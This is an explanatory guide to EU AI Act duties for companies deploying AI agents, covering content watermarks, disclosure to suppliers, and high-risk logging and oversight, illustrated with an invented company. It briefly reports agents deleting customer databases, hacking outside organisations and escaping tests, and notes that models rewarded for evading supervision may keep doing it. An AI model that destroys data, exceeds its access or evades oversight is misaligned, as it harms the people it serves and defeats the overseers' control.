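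A valid signature does not make the statements true or complete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking the signature cannot reveal an unrecorded edit or establish that a scene happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, says that software can leave parts of a file out of the check, so a change to those parts may go unnoticed.

Signed metadata is also easy to lose, because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An image without it could be an ordinary photograph or an AI image that has been uploaded to a website. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter people from removing the metadata, a checker would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which makes sense only if genuine photographs carry it too. Some cameras attach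 it, starting with Leica's M11-P in 2023, but the system is voluntary.

A watermark is part of the content itself. An image generator can build in a pattern too faint to see. A detector later extracts the pattern and compares it with a reference pattern or secret key. The pattern holds less information than metadata but is harder to remove.

How well an image watermark survives editing depends on the edit. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three watermarks, and all remained detectable after compression or blurring. After edits with FLUX.1 Kontext, an AI editor that follows written instructions, detectors found only 16% to 24% of the watermarks in pictures of bedrooms. They found 61% to 75% in another set of pictures, where the edits included lighting changes and small additions. With a different editor, DiffusionCLIP, at least 95% survived. A supplier's claim that its watermark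 is robust is therefore of little use unless the supplier lists the edits it tested.

Metadata and watermarks work better together. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes watermarks that contain a pointer to the signed metadata, so a checker may be able to recover the metadata after a website has removed it.

Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually has several plausible candidates for the next one. In a common method, a secret key divides the candidates into two groups and the model slightly favours one group. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens.

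Suppose half the tokens in ordinary text belong to the favoured group by chance, and the watermark raises this to 60%:

| Text | Favoured tokens expected with the watermark | Chance that ordinary text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 120 | 0.3% |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced by a person | 110 | 9% |
| 40 tokens | 24 | 13% |

The first result is fairly strong evidence of AI. The others are too weak to rely on, since a detector that accepted them would wrongly flag about one in ten ordinary texts. Real methods are more sophisticated, but *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) still lists paraphrasing and translation as major challenges. *Watermarking* (2026) describes strong watermarking as impossible against someone who adapts their attack to remove the mark. It proposes letting detectors report "inconclusive" as well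 as a result for or against.

People can read visible labels without a detector. But anyone can crop them out of an image, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that a forger can paste the Content Credentials logo onto an image that has no credentials.

### Four cases

The invented company could need a mark, a log, both or neither, depending on what happened:

| Event | What a mark could show | What the action log could show |
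|---|---|---|
| The recruitment agent deletes an applicant's file | Nothing, because there is no content to mark | Which agent deleted which file, for which recruiter and with what permission |
| A marketing employee publishes an AI image of a product | That AI made the image, and perhaps which system and when | Nothing, because no agent acted |
| The invoice agent emails a supplier to confirm a payment | That AI wrote the text, if the mark is detectable | That A-014 sent the email, for the head of accounts payable, after payment 88213 |
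| The invoice agent pays €3,480 | Nothing about the payment | The agent, amount, account, permission and result |

In the first case, marking would not help, however serious the loss. The database deletions at the Replit customer and at PocketOS were examples of this. In the second case, the company's website software may record who uploaded the image, but that is an ordinary record of an employee's work.

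Both methods apply to the email, but the mark is weak because a confirmation of about 40 tokens is too short for a reliable watermark, and the supplier may copy the text into another program. Article 50(1) of the AI Act separately covers whether the email must tell the supplier that it is dealing with an AI.

The supplier's invoice in the fourth case might carry its own mark describing how the supplier made it, but only the log, of the two records, would show why the company paid it.

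Whether output needs a mark also depends little on how much harm the agent can do. The recruitment agent can keep someone from getting a job, but a ranking of applicants alone probably needs no mark, because the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 exclude output that only selects or ranks existing content. If the agent also wrote a summary of each application, the summary would normally need a mark.

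### What Article 50(2) and (4) require

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or altered. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The invented company built the invoice agent, so it is the provider and this duty covers the agent's emails.

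The marking duty does not apply to standard editing, to changes that leave the meaning largely intact, or to certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Correcting an employee's grammar needs no mark, but summarising a report does. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the rules, *EU AI Act* (2026), lists translations among the changes that need a mark, whereas the Commission's guidelines list AI translations of text as exempt.

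The guidelines also allow a narrow exemption for business use. It applies only if the output is strictly technical, is intended solely for a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and is protected by safeguards that keep it from outsiders. A maintenance instruction for factory staff could qualify, but an email to a supplier could not.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to make disclosures that people can notice without a tool, so they cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. It covers two kinds of content. The first is deep fakes, meaning realistic AI-made or altered images, audio or video that a person could wrongly take for authentic. The marketing employee's image would count if it made the product look better than it is, and the company, as deployer, would have to label it. Internal material can also count, as in one of the Commission's examples,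 a video in which a realistic AI copy of a chief executive congratulates the staff.

The second kind is AI-generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A company need not label such text if a person has reviewed its substance or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for the publication. For example, a listed company could publish an AI-written sustainability report without a label after its compliance staff reviewed it. But the exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If an agent updates the company's website, the company needs its action log to check whether the agent changed the report after the staff approved it, and so whether the report needs a label.

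The guidelines describe the marking duty in Article 50(2) as concerning how content was created, not who created it, and advise providers not to process information about the creator to meet it. An action log has to include that information, so the company cannot turn its marking system into a log by adding employees' names to the marks.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were on the market before that day had until 2 December to meet the marking duty. This grace period did not extend to deployers' labels. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

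AI-generated images, audio and video made before 2 August need no mark or label now. But a text on a matter of public interest needs a label if the company publishes it on or after that date without the required review, even if AI wrote it earlier. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

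### The code of practice of June 2026

Article 50 sets goals for marking AI-generated content but does not prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June, sets out more detailed measures. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. But authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it, while companies that do not sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions.

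Providers who sign the code must use both signed metadata and a watermark for most images, audio and video, and for text in a container such as a PDF, Word or HTML file. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that C2PA's standard is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it.

Free-form text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata and needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens is exempt from watermarking because current methods are too unreliable at that length. The invoice agent's 40-token confirmation would need no watermark under the code. If the agent sends the confirmation in HTML, it might still count as text in a container and need signed metadata. The company can avoid this uncertainty by attaching the metadata, though the supplier's mail program may not display it.

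Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge, and try to preserve metadata on material that users feed into their systems. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work with those of other providers in at least a basic way. Otherwise, someone checking an image may have to try each company's detector.

The code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it and the time. A mark with these details could show that a certain product made an image at 14:20, but not which employee or agent requested it. Providers may also keep a "log", which the code defines as word-for-word copies of content that they can search later. This would help a provider recognise a text as its own, but would not record a payment or a deletion. Under the code, this option creates no general commitment to record prompts or users' interactions.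 Signing the code therefore does not give the invented company an action log.

Deployers who sign must label deep fakes and the relevant texts with an icon based on the letters "AI", or with an equivalent label. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start or another recognisable sound.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the deployers' section. A company that builds an agent on one of these providers' models may be able to use the provider's marking system. The company remains responsible for its own agent's output, so it should check that the marks are still there after the agent processes the output.

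### Do agents' actions need labels?

Before the code and guidelines appeared, it was unclear whether "outputs" in Article 50(2) included actions. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (2025), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued that they probably did. Chan concluded that providers likely had to label agents' web requests (including online payments) and browser actions (such as mouse clicks).

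The argument that Article 50(2) covers agents' actions starts from its wording. The article applies to systems that generate text, images, audio or video, but it requires marks on "the outputs of the AI system". The Act's definition of an AI system gives an open-ended list of example outputs, which includes decisions affecting "physical or virtual environments". A purchase is such a decision. Agents also express many of their actions as text, which the article expressly covers.

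Chan also argues that a label could help social media platforms filter or count likes and shares made by agents, which people may otherwise mistake for human opinion. The label could be as simple as a line in the web request stating that AI generated the request.

Chan also argued that the recipient must be able to verify who created a label and whether anyone has altered it. Otherwise, someone could discredit a human's message by marking it as AI-generated. A digital signature from the agent's provider would prevent this, but would not stop someone from deleting the label. Watermarks are a poor substitute because web requests are often short and must follow an exact format.

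The Commission took a narrower view in paragraph 63 of its guidelines, which requires marks when an agent's action results in AI-generated text, images, audio or video that people can perceive. The paragraph excludes intermediate steps, such as a model's reasoning, and actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as web requests and browser actions. Messages that agents exchange only with each other are also exempt. The final code covers audio, images, video and text, and omits the wording on web requests and browser actions that Chan had proposed.

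Chan's reading fits the word "outputs" better, but taken literally it would cover far too much. Chan acknowledges this, noting that a model also generates probabilities for each possible next token, which would be pointless to mark because most users never see them. The rule needs a limit based on its purpose, and the Commission limits it to outputs that people are meant to perceive. This works well for the €3,480 payment, because the request passes between two programs and nobody could mistake it for a human opinion.

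The Commission's limit works less well for social media. An agent's comment on a post would need a mark, but its click on "like" appears to be exempt because it is a browser action, even though people see the total number of likes and may be influenced by it. The guidelines' examples suggest that likes are exempt, although one could argue that the rule covers them because the agent's user means people to perceive them.

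The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still adopt a reading closer to Chan's. Until it rules, national authorities will probably follow the guidelines, and a company that leaves its agents' payments unlabelled runs little risk under Article 50(2).

The company's own payment records already identify the agent, so a label would add little even if the court sided with Chan. Chan suggests that labels could also carry a provider's identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user, so that a platform could report misuse to the provider. These details would help an outside recipient more than a bare "AI" label, but Article 50 does not require them.

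## Disclosing an agent to the people it deals with under the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI (European Commission, *Article 50*). A payment between two programs needs no AI label, but the agent that made it may also deal with people. For example, if a supplier's bookkeeper emails the invoice agent about a late payment, the reply could easily look like an employee's, so the rule applies.

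The duty has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026, because the grace period for content marking does not cover it.

### Who must disclose, and to whom

Only the provider owes this duty. For the invoice agent, the provider is the invented company, which built the agent for its own use. The developer of the underlying language model does not owe the duty, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to models as such. For the recruitment agent, the provider is the vendor. That could change if the company retrained the agent on its own data and put it into service under its own name, because the European Commission would then treat the company as the provider of a new system.

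A company that uses a bought agent unchanged has no duty under Article 50(1), but two lawyers from the firm Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that it may still have to cooperate. For example, its email template should not cut off the vendor's built-in notice.

Tests before launch are exempt unless they take place in real-world conditions. If the company tries out the invoice agent on ten real suppliers, the suppliers' staff need to know that an AI is writing to them.

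The European Commission sets four conditions, all of which must be met:

- **The system is an AI system.** A fixed out-of-office reply is not.
- **It can hold a two-way exchange.** One message and one reply are enough, and the AI may write first. A spam filter does not qualify.
- **The exchange is direct.** If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, properly reviews it and sends it, the employee is the one communicating. The mere possibility that someone could step in does not remove the duty.
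- **The other party is a human being.** Someone acting for a company counts, so the bookkeeper does.

### What the guidelines require of agents

The Act does not mention agents, but the European Commission devotes a paragraph to them in its July 2026 guidelines. According to the Commission, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, the provider should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that the agent identifies itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with someone.

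The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including when the agent relies on another AI system's output.

The disclosure duty does not cover background calls between AI systems if their output is not meant to reach a person. But a provider cannot avoid the duty by placing a second agent between the first agent and the person. If the invoice agent passed its messages to another agent that wrote to suppliers, the suppliers would still have to be told that they were dealing with an AI.

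The Stibbe lawyers note that the guidelines extend the duty to more agents. Article 50(1) applies to systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas the guidelines include any agent "capable" of it. An agent designed only to read invoices but able to send email could fall outside the Act's wording and still be covered by the guidelines.

DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) says an agent should identify itself whenever contact with a person is possible, which is broader than the Commission's "reasonably likely". The difference affects agents such as the bank-details agent, which communicates only with other programs, although an engineer could conceivably send it a question. Under the Commission's wording, that agent probably needs no notice unless people start to use it directly.

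### Does an agent have to say whom it acts for?

Article 50(1) requires only that people know "they are interacting with an AI system" and does not mention the person or company behind the system. The European Commission justifies its addition to this requirement by the need for transparency about who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.

The best argument for the Commission's reading is the purpose of Article 50, which includes reducing impersonation and fraud. A bookkeeper who learns only that "an AI" has asked about a bank account cannot judge whether to answer.

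The argument against it rests on the Act's wording and on what lawmakers left out of the 2026 amendments. Conventus Law, commenting on the draft guidelines, notes that the Commission considered using those amendments to add agentic concepts to the Act and decided not to. A company facing a fine could argue that non-binding guidelines cannot create a duty the Act does not contain.

The company would have the better case on the text of Article 50(1) alone, because an email headed "Written by an AI agent" gives the bookkeeper all the information the article mentions. A national authority may still expect to see whom the agent acts for, and adding a name takes only a few words, so there is little reason to leave it out.

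The invented company also has to decide which name to give. Its access tokens name the head of accounts payable, but the supplier's contract is with the company. EU law often uses "person" for companies as well as humans, so the company's name is probably enough. It is also more useful to the supplier and keeps an employee's name out of thousands of automated emails.

### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI system if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. To demonstrate that it would be, the provider must first identify the people likely to encounter the system, including those it did not design the system for, and then assess what an average member of that group would notice in the circumstances.

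The European Commission wants the exception to disclosure read narrowly, so that it covers only cases with "almost no doubt left". People's general awareness that chatbots and agents exist is not enough. A chatbot on a public helpdesk does not qualify, because customers may think an employee is writing the replies.

The Commission's examples of an obvious case include an internal assistant, such as one for personnel, procurement or IT questions, used by properly trained staff who know they are using AI. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, gives the same example in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, so at least one national authority seems likely to accept it.

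The exception depends on both the training and the setting. If an employee who has taken the company's AI course opens a window called "AI assistant" and asks about an invoice, the company does not need to give further notice. But a temporary worker who started on Monday might receive an email from "Accounts Payable" asking whether a delivery arrived, and assume a colleague wrote it. A company that relies on the exception should therefore record who has had the training, and should not apply the exception to messages that look like ordinary mail.

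### The invoice agent's four kinds of contact

Article 50(1) applies to only some of what the invoice agent does:

| What the agent does | Does Article 50(1) apply? | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the supplier to confirm a payment | Yes, because a person may have sent the invoice and may answer | AI label at the top, with the company's name |
| Reports a doubtful invoice to an employee | Yes, unless training and setting make the AI obvious | "From the AI invoice agent", repeated when it asks for approval |
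| Asks the bank-details agent to check an account number | No, because the answer goes to another program | None |
| Pays €3,480 | No, because the request goes to the payment system | None |

If the supplier's own software sent the invoice and no person reads the confirmation, nobody has interacted with the agent. The company cannot tell from the email whether this is the case, so it should put the notice on every confirmation.

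Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people no later than their first interaction, and to meet any accessibility rules that apply. The European Commission counts a first interaction separately for each person. One introductory email to the supplier in August would not inform a bookkeeper who took over the mailbox in October, which is another reason to label every email.

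The report to the employee needs more thought when it includes the bank-details agent's answer, because the invoice agent is then relying on another AI's output at a key step. The disclosure duty still doesn't cover the exchange between the two agents. A line such as "An AI agent checked this account number; no employee has confirmed it" would also help the employee decide whether to ring the supplier.

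A sufficient notice to the supplier could read:

> This email comes from an AI agent acting for [company name]. We have paid your invoice of €3,480. To speak to a person in accounts payable, call [number].

The phone number is not a legal requirement, but it gives the supplier a way to query the payment. This version would be insufficient:

> We have paid your invoice of €3,480. Kind regards, Sam, Accounts Payable Assistant. Our services may use AI. See our terms and conditions.

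The name "Sam" suggests a human being, and the European Commission considers a generic reference to an "assistant" ambiguous. AKOS rejects even "I am a digital assistant". The remark about "our services" does not make clear whether AI wrote this email, and few people read terms and conditions. A hidden watermark would not make the notice adequate, because the bookkeeper could not see it.

If the bookkeeper asks whether Sam is a person, the agent has to disclose that it is an AI. Providers must design for such questions, and for exchanges where the other person seems confused about who they are dealing with. Otherwise, a single prominent notice is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and complaints handling.

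### Disclosure without a register or a log

If the accounts department had put a sufficient notice at the top of every email, the company could have complied with Article 50(1) towards its suppliers even before the security team discovered the invoice agent. It would still have had no register entry for the agent and no record that distinguished the agent's payments from the clerk's.

In other cases the duty does not apply. The recruitment agent ranks applicants for recruiters and never writes to the applicants, so Article 50(1) gives them no right to a notice. The Act has separate rules for such high-risk uses. An assistant for trained staff may be exempt even if it can open every file in the company. Article 50(1) does not require a provider to list its agents, limit their access or record their actions.

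A register makes the duty easier to meet, because the company cannot add a notice to an agent it has not found. If a salesperson builds an agent without approval and lets it answer customers from a company address, the company may well be the provider, since the agent appears under the company's name. It would be sensible for each register entry to show whether the agent can contact people, whom it can contact and where its notice appears.

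### Proving an agent's identity with a digital wallet

People dealing with an honest agent learn from the disclosure what they are dealing with, but the disclosure does not prove who sent the agent, because a fraudster can copy it. The forged email of March 2027, for example, could have opened with "This email comes from an AI agent acting for" the packaging supplier.

The European Commission encourages agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. In a footnote, it suggests using EU Digital Identity Wallets or the proposed European Business Wallets. Both would hold electronic attestations, which are signed statements about a person, a company or, in this case, an agent. For the packaging supplier, the process might work like this:

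1. An issuer that others trust checks the supplier's legal identity and signs a statement that a particular agent may send invoices for it.
2. The supplier's wallet stores the statement.
3. The agent presents the statement when it sends an invoice.
4. The invented company's software checks the signature, the agent's authority and whether the issuer has withdrawn the statement.

The forged email would fail at step 4 because it would have no valid statement. The check protects the company only if it refuses invoices without one, which it could not reasonably do while most suppliers have no wallet. The statement would also remain valid if a prompt injection misled the supplier's genuine agent.

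Member states had to make Digital Identity Wallets available to citizens, residents and businesses by 2026, according to Biometric Update's *EU digital wallet framework finally adopted for digital ID paradigm shift*, but Otsuka and colleagues describe the wallets as designed for citizens. Business Wallets look like a better fit for an agent that acts for a company. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026) lists managing representation rights digitally among their functions.

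The law needed for Business Wallets has not yet been passed. MLex's *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval* reports an early step in September 2026. EU leaders have asked for a final agreement before the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification*. The guidelines present the wallets as one possible means of disclosure, so a plain label at the top of an email would remain acceptable even once the wallets exist.

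### Do the rules overlook agents?

Nair (2026), in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, argues that the Commission wrote its guidance for chatbots and left agents "structurally invisible". The documents are the code of practice on marking, the Commission's opinion on that code, and the July guidelines. According to the article's headline, none of them mentions agents.

Nair's conclusion is wrong about the guidelines, which specify what agents must disclose, to whom and when, and give an agent's email with an AI label as an example. They also distinguish ag
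outputs that need marks from those that do not. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* concludes, contrary to Nair, that the guidelines give Article 50(1) a "decisively agentic reading".

Nair also finds no guidance on when an agent should disclose itself if it consults five sources, drafts a document and submits it to another company's platform. The guidelines resolve most of this. The agent need not identify itself to the software of the websites it consults, but it should do so when it reports to its user, and again if someone at the platform is reasonably likely to deal with it. The guidelines don't specify how likely "reasonably likely" is, and their list of key steps ends in "etc.", so providers still have to use their own judgement.

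A better criticism is that Article 50(1) protects only people who communicate with an agent, not everyone it affects. The customer who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list never exchanged a message with the assistant that took it away. If the same thing happened in the EU, Article 50(1) would not entitle that customer to notice, and only the gym's records could show what had happened.

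### Supervision, penalties and the first cases

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The European Commission adds to these the AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The invoice agent uses another firm's model, so it falls under a national authority.

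Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including the supplier's bookkeeper, can complain to an authority, which can also act on its own initiative. The authority can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). On 6 August, after the duty had begun, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had yet to appoint its authority, which left people there without a way to complain.

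The maximum fines are the same as for content marking. If the invented company had a worldwide turnover of €600 million, its maximum fine would be €18 million, because 3% of its turnover exceeds €15 million. For small firms the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. Authorities must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how far the company cooperated. A missing label on a few payment confirmations would be unlikely to bring a fine near the maximum.

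Signing the June code of practice would not help the company here, because the code covers content marking and labels. For Article 50(1), providers choose their own measures and take the guidelines into account.

Early enforcement of the Act has concentrated on duties other than disclosure. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that in its first formal requests for information, the Commission asked developers of general-purpose models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The dispute is over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, attributes the difficulty to the Act's origins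 as product legislation, built around the moment when a system goes on the market or into service.

Neither of these first cases concerns whether an agent told someone it was an AI, so providers have no decision from them on how much training makes it obvious that an internal assistant is an AI, or on whether an authority would fine a company whose agent said it was an AI but did not name the company.

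## Keeping the logs and oversight the EU AI Act requires for high-risk uses

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will require the invented company to tell applicants about its recruitment agent, which Article 50(1) does not. The rules will also require logs, human oversight and incident reports. They will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Few agents inside companies will fall under these rules. In the invented company, the rules should cover the recruitment agent but ordinarily not the invoice agent, even if both use the same language model.

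### How to decide whether an agent is high-risk

Article 6 of the Act makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess, as with many medical devices. The second is when its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

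Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not its design. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is not.

| Question | Recruitment agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is it part of a regulated product? | No | No |
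| Does Annex III list its intended use? | Yes, under employment | No |
| Can the Article 6(3) exception apply? | No, because it profiles applicants | Not needed |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The vendor cannot avoid this result by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* says the European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not change what a system is for. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

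Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepare for someone else's assessment. An agent that only converts applications into a common format might qualify.

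The exception never covers a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. The recruitment agent does this when it ranks applicants by suitability, so it is high-risk however careful the recruiters are.

A provider that relies on the exception must write down its assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shortened the database entry but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

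Splitting the work between several agents does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules either. Suppose one agent extracts applicants' skills, a second scores them and a third sorts the scores. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as a whole, and exclude only genuinely separable parts that do preparatory or procedural work and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. The skills extractor would probably not count as separable, because the scores depend on what it extracts.

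The invoice agent could become high-risk if the company gave it new tasks. Annex III lists assessing a person's creditworthiness, which could cover credit checks on the many suppliers who are sole traders. It also lists monitoring workers' performance, so the agent might become high-risk if the head of accounts payable asked it to rank clerks by how well they handle doubtful invoices. The agent could do either task without a new tool or permission, so the company should review the classification whenever an agent's purpose changes and record the result in the agent register.

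### When a general-purpose agent gets a high-risk task

If the company also buys a general office assistant and a recruiter asks it to pick the best five of 40 applications, the vendor's description of the product largely determines who is responsible.

If the vendor presents the assistant as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, recruitment counts as one of its intended purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take this position, especially for uses that are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service has no effect if the advertising shows the assistant comparing CVs. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the company is its deployer.

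If the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, the company may become the provider. Under Article 25, this happens to a deployer that:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already in use or on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The third case could apply here. The company would then have to carry out the provider's duties, such as managing risks, writing technical documentation and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Normally the original vendor must help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. But under the amended Article 25, a vendor that clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk does not have to help, so the company could have to document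 a system it cannot examine.

It is unclear whether a single request from a recruiter changes the assistant's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the company can reduce the risk by keeping the assistant out of the personnel system and telling recruiters which tool they may use. Recruiters could still paste in applications by hand, so the company should also check how they use the assistant.

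The recruitment agent's vendor has a similar problem with its own suppliers. Article 25 requires the vendor to agree in writing with the model's developer on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking either this duty or the duty to help a new provider.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

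| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service on the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a change |

The third row matters for the invented company, which bought its recruitment agent before December 2027. If the vendor doesn't change the design, neither the vendor nor the company has to meet the new requirements. The exemption covers a type of system as well as individual copies, so if the vendor sold its first copy in November 2027, another employer could buy the same agent in March 2028 and the exemption would still apply.

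Vendors often change their agents by adding tools or switching to newer models. The Act does not specify which of these updates count as significant, so the company should ask the vendor to announce updates in advance and state whether each one ends the exemption. The company should start collecting logs before any such announcement, because the agent could suddenly become subject to every duty.

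### What the provider and the deployer have to do

The 2026 amendment moved the dates but left the articles on logging, oversight and deployers' duties as they were. Each duty helps with some of the questions a company has about its agents:

| Duty | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | What did the agent do? | For whom it acted, and what else it could reach |
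| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | What did it do some months ago? | Actions recorded only in systems outside the duty |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Who can overrule or stop it? | Who is responsible for its access and retirement |
| Informing people (Article 26) | Is a high-risk agent at work here? | Which other agents are at work |
| Monitoring (Article 26) | Does it still work as intended? | Why its behaviour has changed |
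| Incident reports (Article 73) | Who answers to the authorities? | Who pays compensation |

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help reveal risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum fields only for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The recruitment agent's log might therefore show each ranking without naming the recruiter who requested it or the permission the agent used. The company needs to ask the vendor for those fields.

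The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. If the recruitment agent runs entirely on the vendor's computers, the vendor may control every log and leave the company with none to keep, so the contract should give the company a copy.

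Six months may also be too short for a recruitment agent. Suppose the company rejects an applicant in January, and in September the applicant complains of discrimination. If the company deleted its logs after six months, it could not show how the agent ranked that applicant or whether it ranked similar people differently. Since the retention period must suit the purpose, the company has a good argument for keeping these logs until the time limit for such complaints has passed.

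Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The company deploying the agent must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

A recruiter can have all of these and still exercise little oversight. If the agent shows only the ten highest-ranked of 75 applicants, the recruiter may reject any of the ten but never sees the other 65. The vendor could add five applications chosen at random from those 65 and hide the ranks until the recruiter has read all 15. If recruiters often prefer one of the five, the ranking is probably poor.

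Nannini and colleagues want important limits to be enforced outside the model. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful results, so if evading supervision has brought rewards, a model may do it even when its instructions forbid it. Some actions may also need approval in advance, because a later review could not recall a rejection letter the agent had already sent. The Act does not require approval for every action, since oversight only has to be appropriate and proportionate to the risk. While a letter waits for approval, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on it.

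They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented. The Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support gives some protection against this. A recruiter who has two minutes to review each list of applicants lacks that support, and the company should expect to be held responsible for that itself.

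Article 26 requires an employer to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. These workers would include employees who apply for another post in the company. The article also requires deployers to tell people, including outside applicants, when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A line in the job advertisement could serve as this notice if applicants are likely to read it. The notice need not explain an applicant's ranking, but Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to ask what part the system played.

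The company must also monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions. As far as it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay.

Suppose the company runs 200 saved applications through the agent every month, half of them from people over 50. In February 2028 the agent puts 48 of those 100 applicants in the top half, but in May it puts only 31 there. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall. The company should suspend the agent while looking for the cause, and check whether the live rankings since February show the same pattern.

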